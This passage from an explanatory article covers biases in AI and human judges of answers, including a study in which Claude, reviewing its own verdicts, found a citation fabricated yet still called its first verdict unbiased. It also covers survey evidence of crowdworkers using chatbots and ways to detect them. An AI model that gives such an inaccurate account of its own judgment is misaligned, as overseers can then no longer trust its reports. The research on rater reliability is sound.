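Claude got 106 of these comparisons wrong under ordinary instructions. Reviewing corrected 28 of them, while a warning corrected 62. The review typically found that a citation was fabricated and the claim false, but still concluded that the first verdict had been unbiased.

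The test can't show whether the two remedies overcorrect the judge's weights. The answer with citations was always wrong, so a judge that had become suspicious of every citation would also have scored higher. In the ibuprofen example, that judge might mark down the correct answer for linking to a health service. A better test would include correct answers with real sources. Yin and colleagues also used questions with clear factual answers, so it is unknown how well the remedies work for advice or stories.

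In Ding and colleagues' experiment, random citations raised people's trust, so human raters might benefit from the same warning. Researchers could test this by warning half of a group of raters and giving all of them answers with real, irrelevant and invented sources.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

All these safeguards depend on developers knowing whether a verdict came from a person. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had paid crowdworkers to write text, 44 had noticed workers using language models. Among those with more than five years' experience of such studies, 60% had, perhaps because they had run more studies or knew better what to look for.

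These are shares of researchers, not workers. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of workers relied on language models to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on the recruitment site Prolific said they used them for open-ended questions. The survey may overstate the problem because researchers who had encountered the problem were more likely to respond, but it may also understate it because careful use of language models is hard to detect.

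None of these figures covers people who rate AI answers, who could use chatbots more or less often. Choosing between two answers takes less effort than writing a paragraph, so raters have less to gain from a chatbot. But a click also has no writing style that could reveal chatbot use. Almost two-thirds of the researchers who noticed AI use had relied on an AI-like style as a sign, and the same share had relied on unusually fast work.

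Raters defer most completely when they copy a chatbot's verdict. Suppose a third of the raters in the ibuprofen example copy a chatbot that always picks the fluent, wrong answer, and the rest still choose the correct one 73% of the time. The correct answer then wins only 49% of comparisons, so training starts to favour the wrong one, even though no rater's own standards have changed.

If the chatbot judged better than the raters, copying its verdicts would improve the labels, but the developer could have asked the chatbot directly for less money. More seriously, many raters may copy the same mistakes, which averaging can't remove. If three of five raters consulted the same chatbot, their verdicts would probably match, and Wang and colleagues' outlier filter might discard the verdicts of the two who had judged for themselves.

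The companies that supplied raters to Wang and colleagues took steps to enforce a ban on AI tools. Researchers who collect text also disable copying and pasting or show the task as an image. According to Velutharambath and colleagues, such obstacles can reduce AI use but not eliminate it. Some researchers prefer a small in-house team whose work they can check at random.

In earlier experiments, paying people for accuracy made them modestly more careful with AI answers, but it could backfire here because a rater who thinks the chatbot judges better than she does would have more reason to copy it. Developers could instead mix in pairs of answers that people find easy to judge but popular chatbots are known to get wrong. A rater who repeatedly made the same mistakes as the chatbots would stand out, though developers would have to keep replacing the pairs as the chatbots improved.
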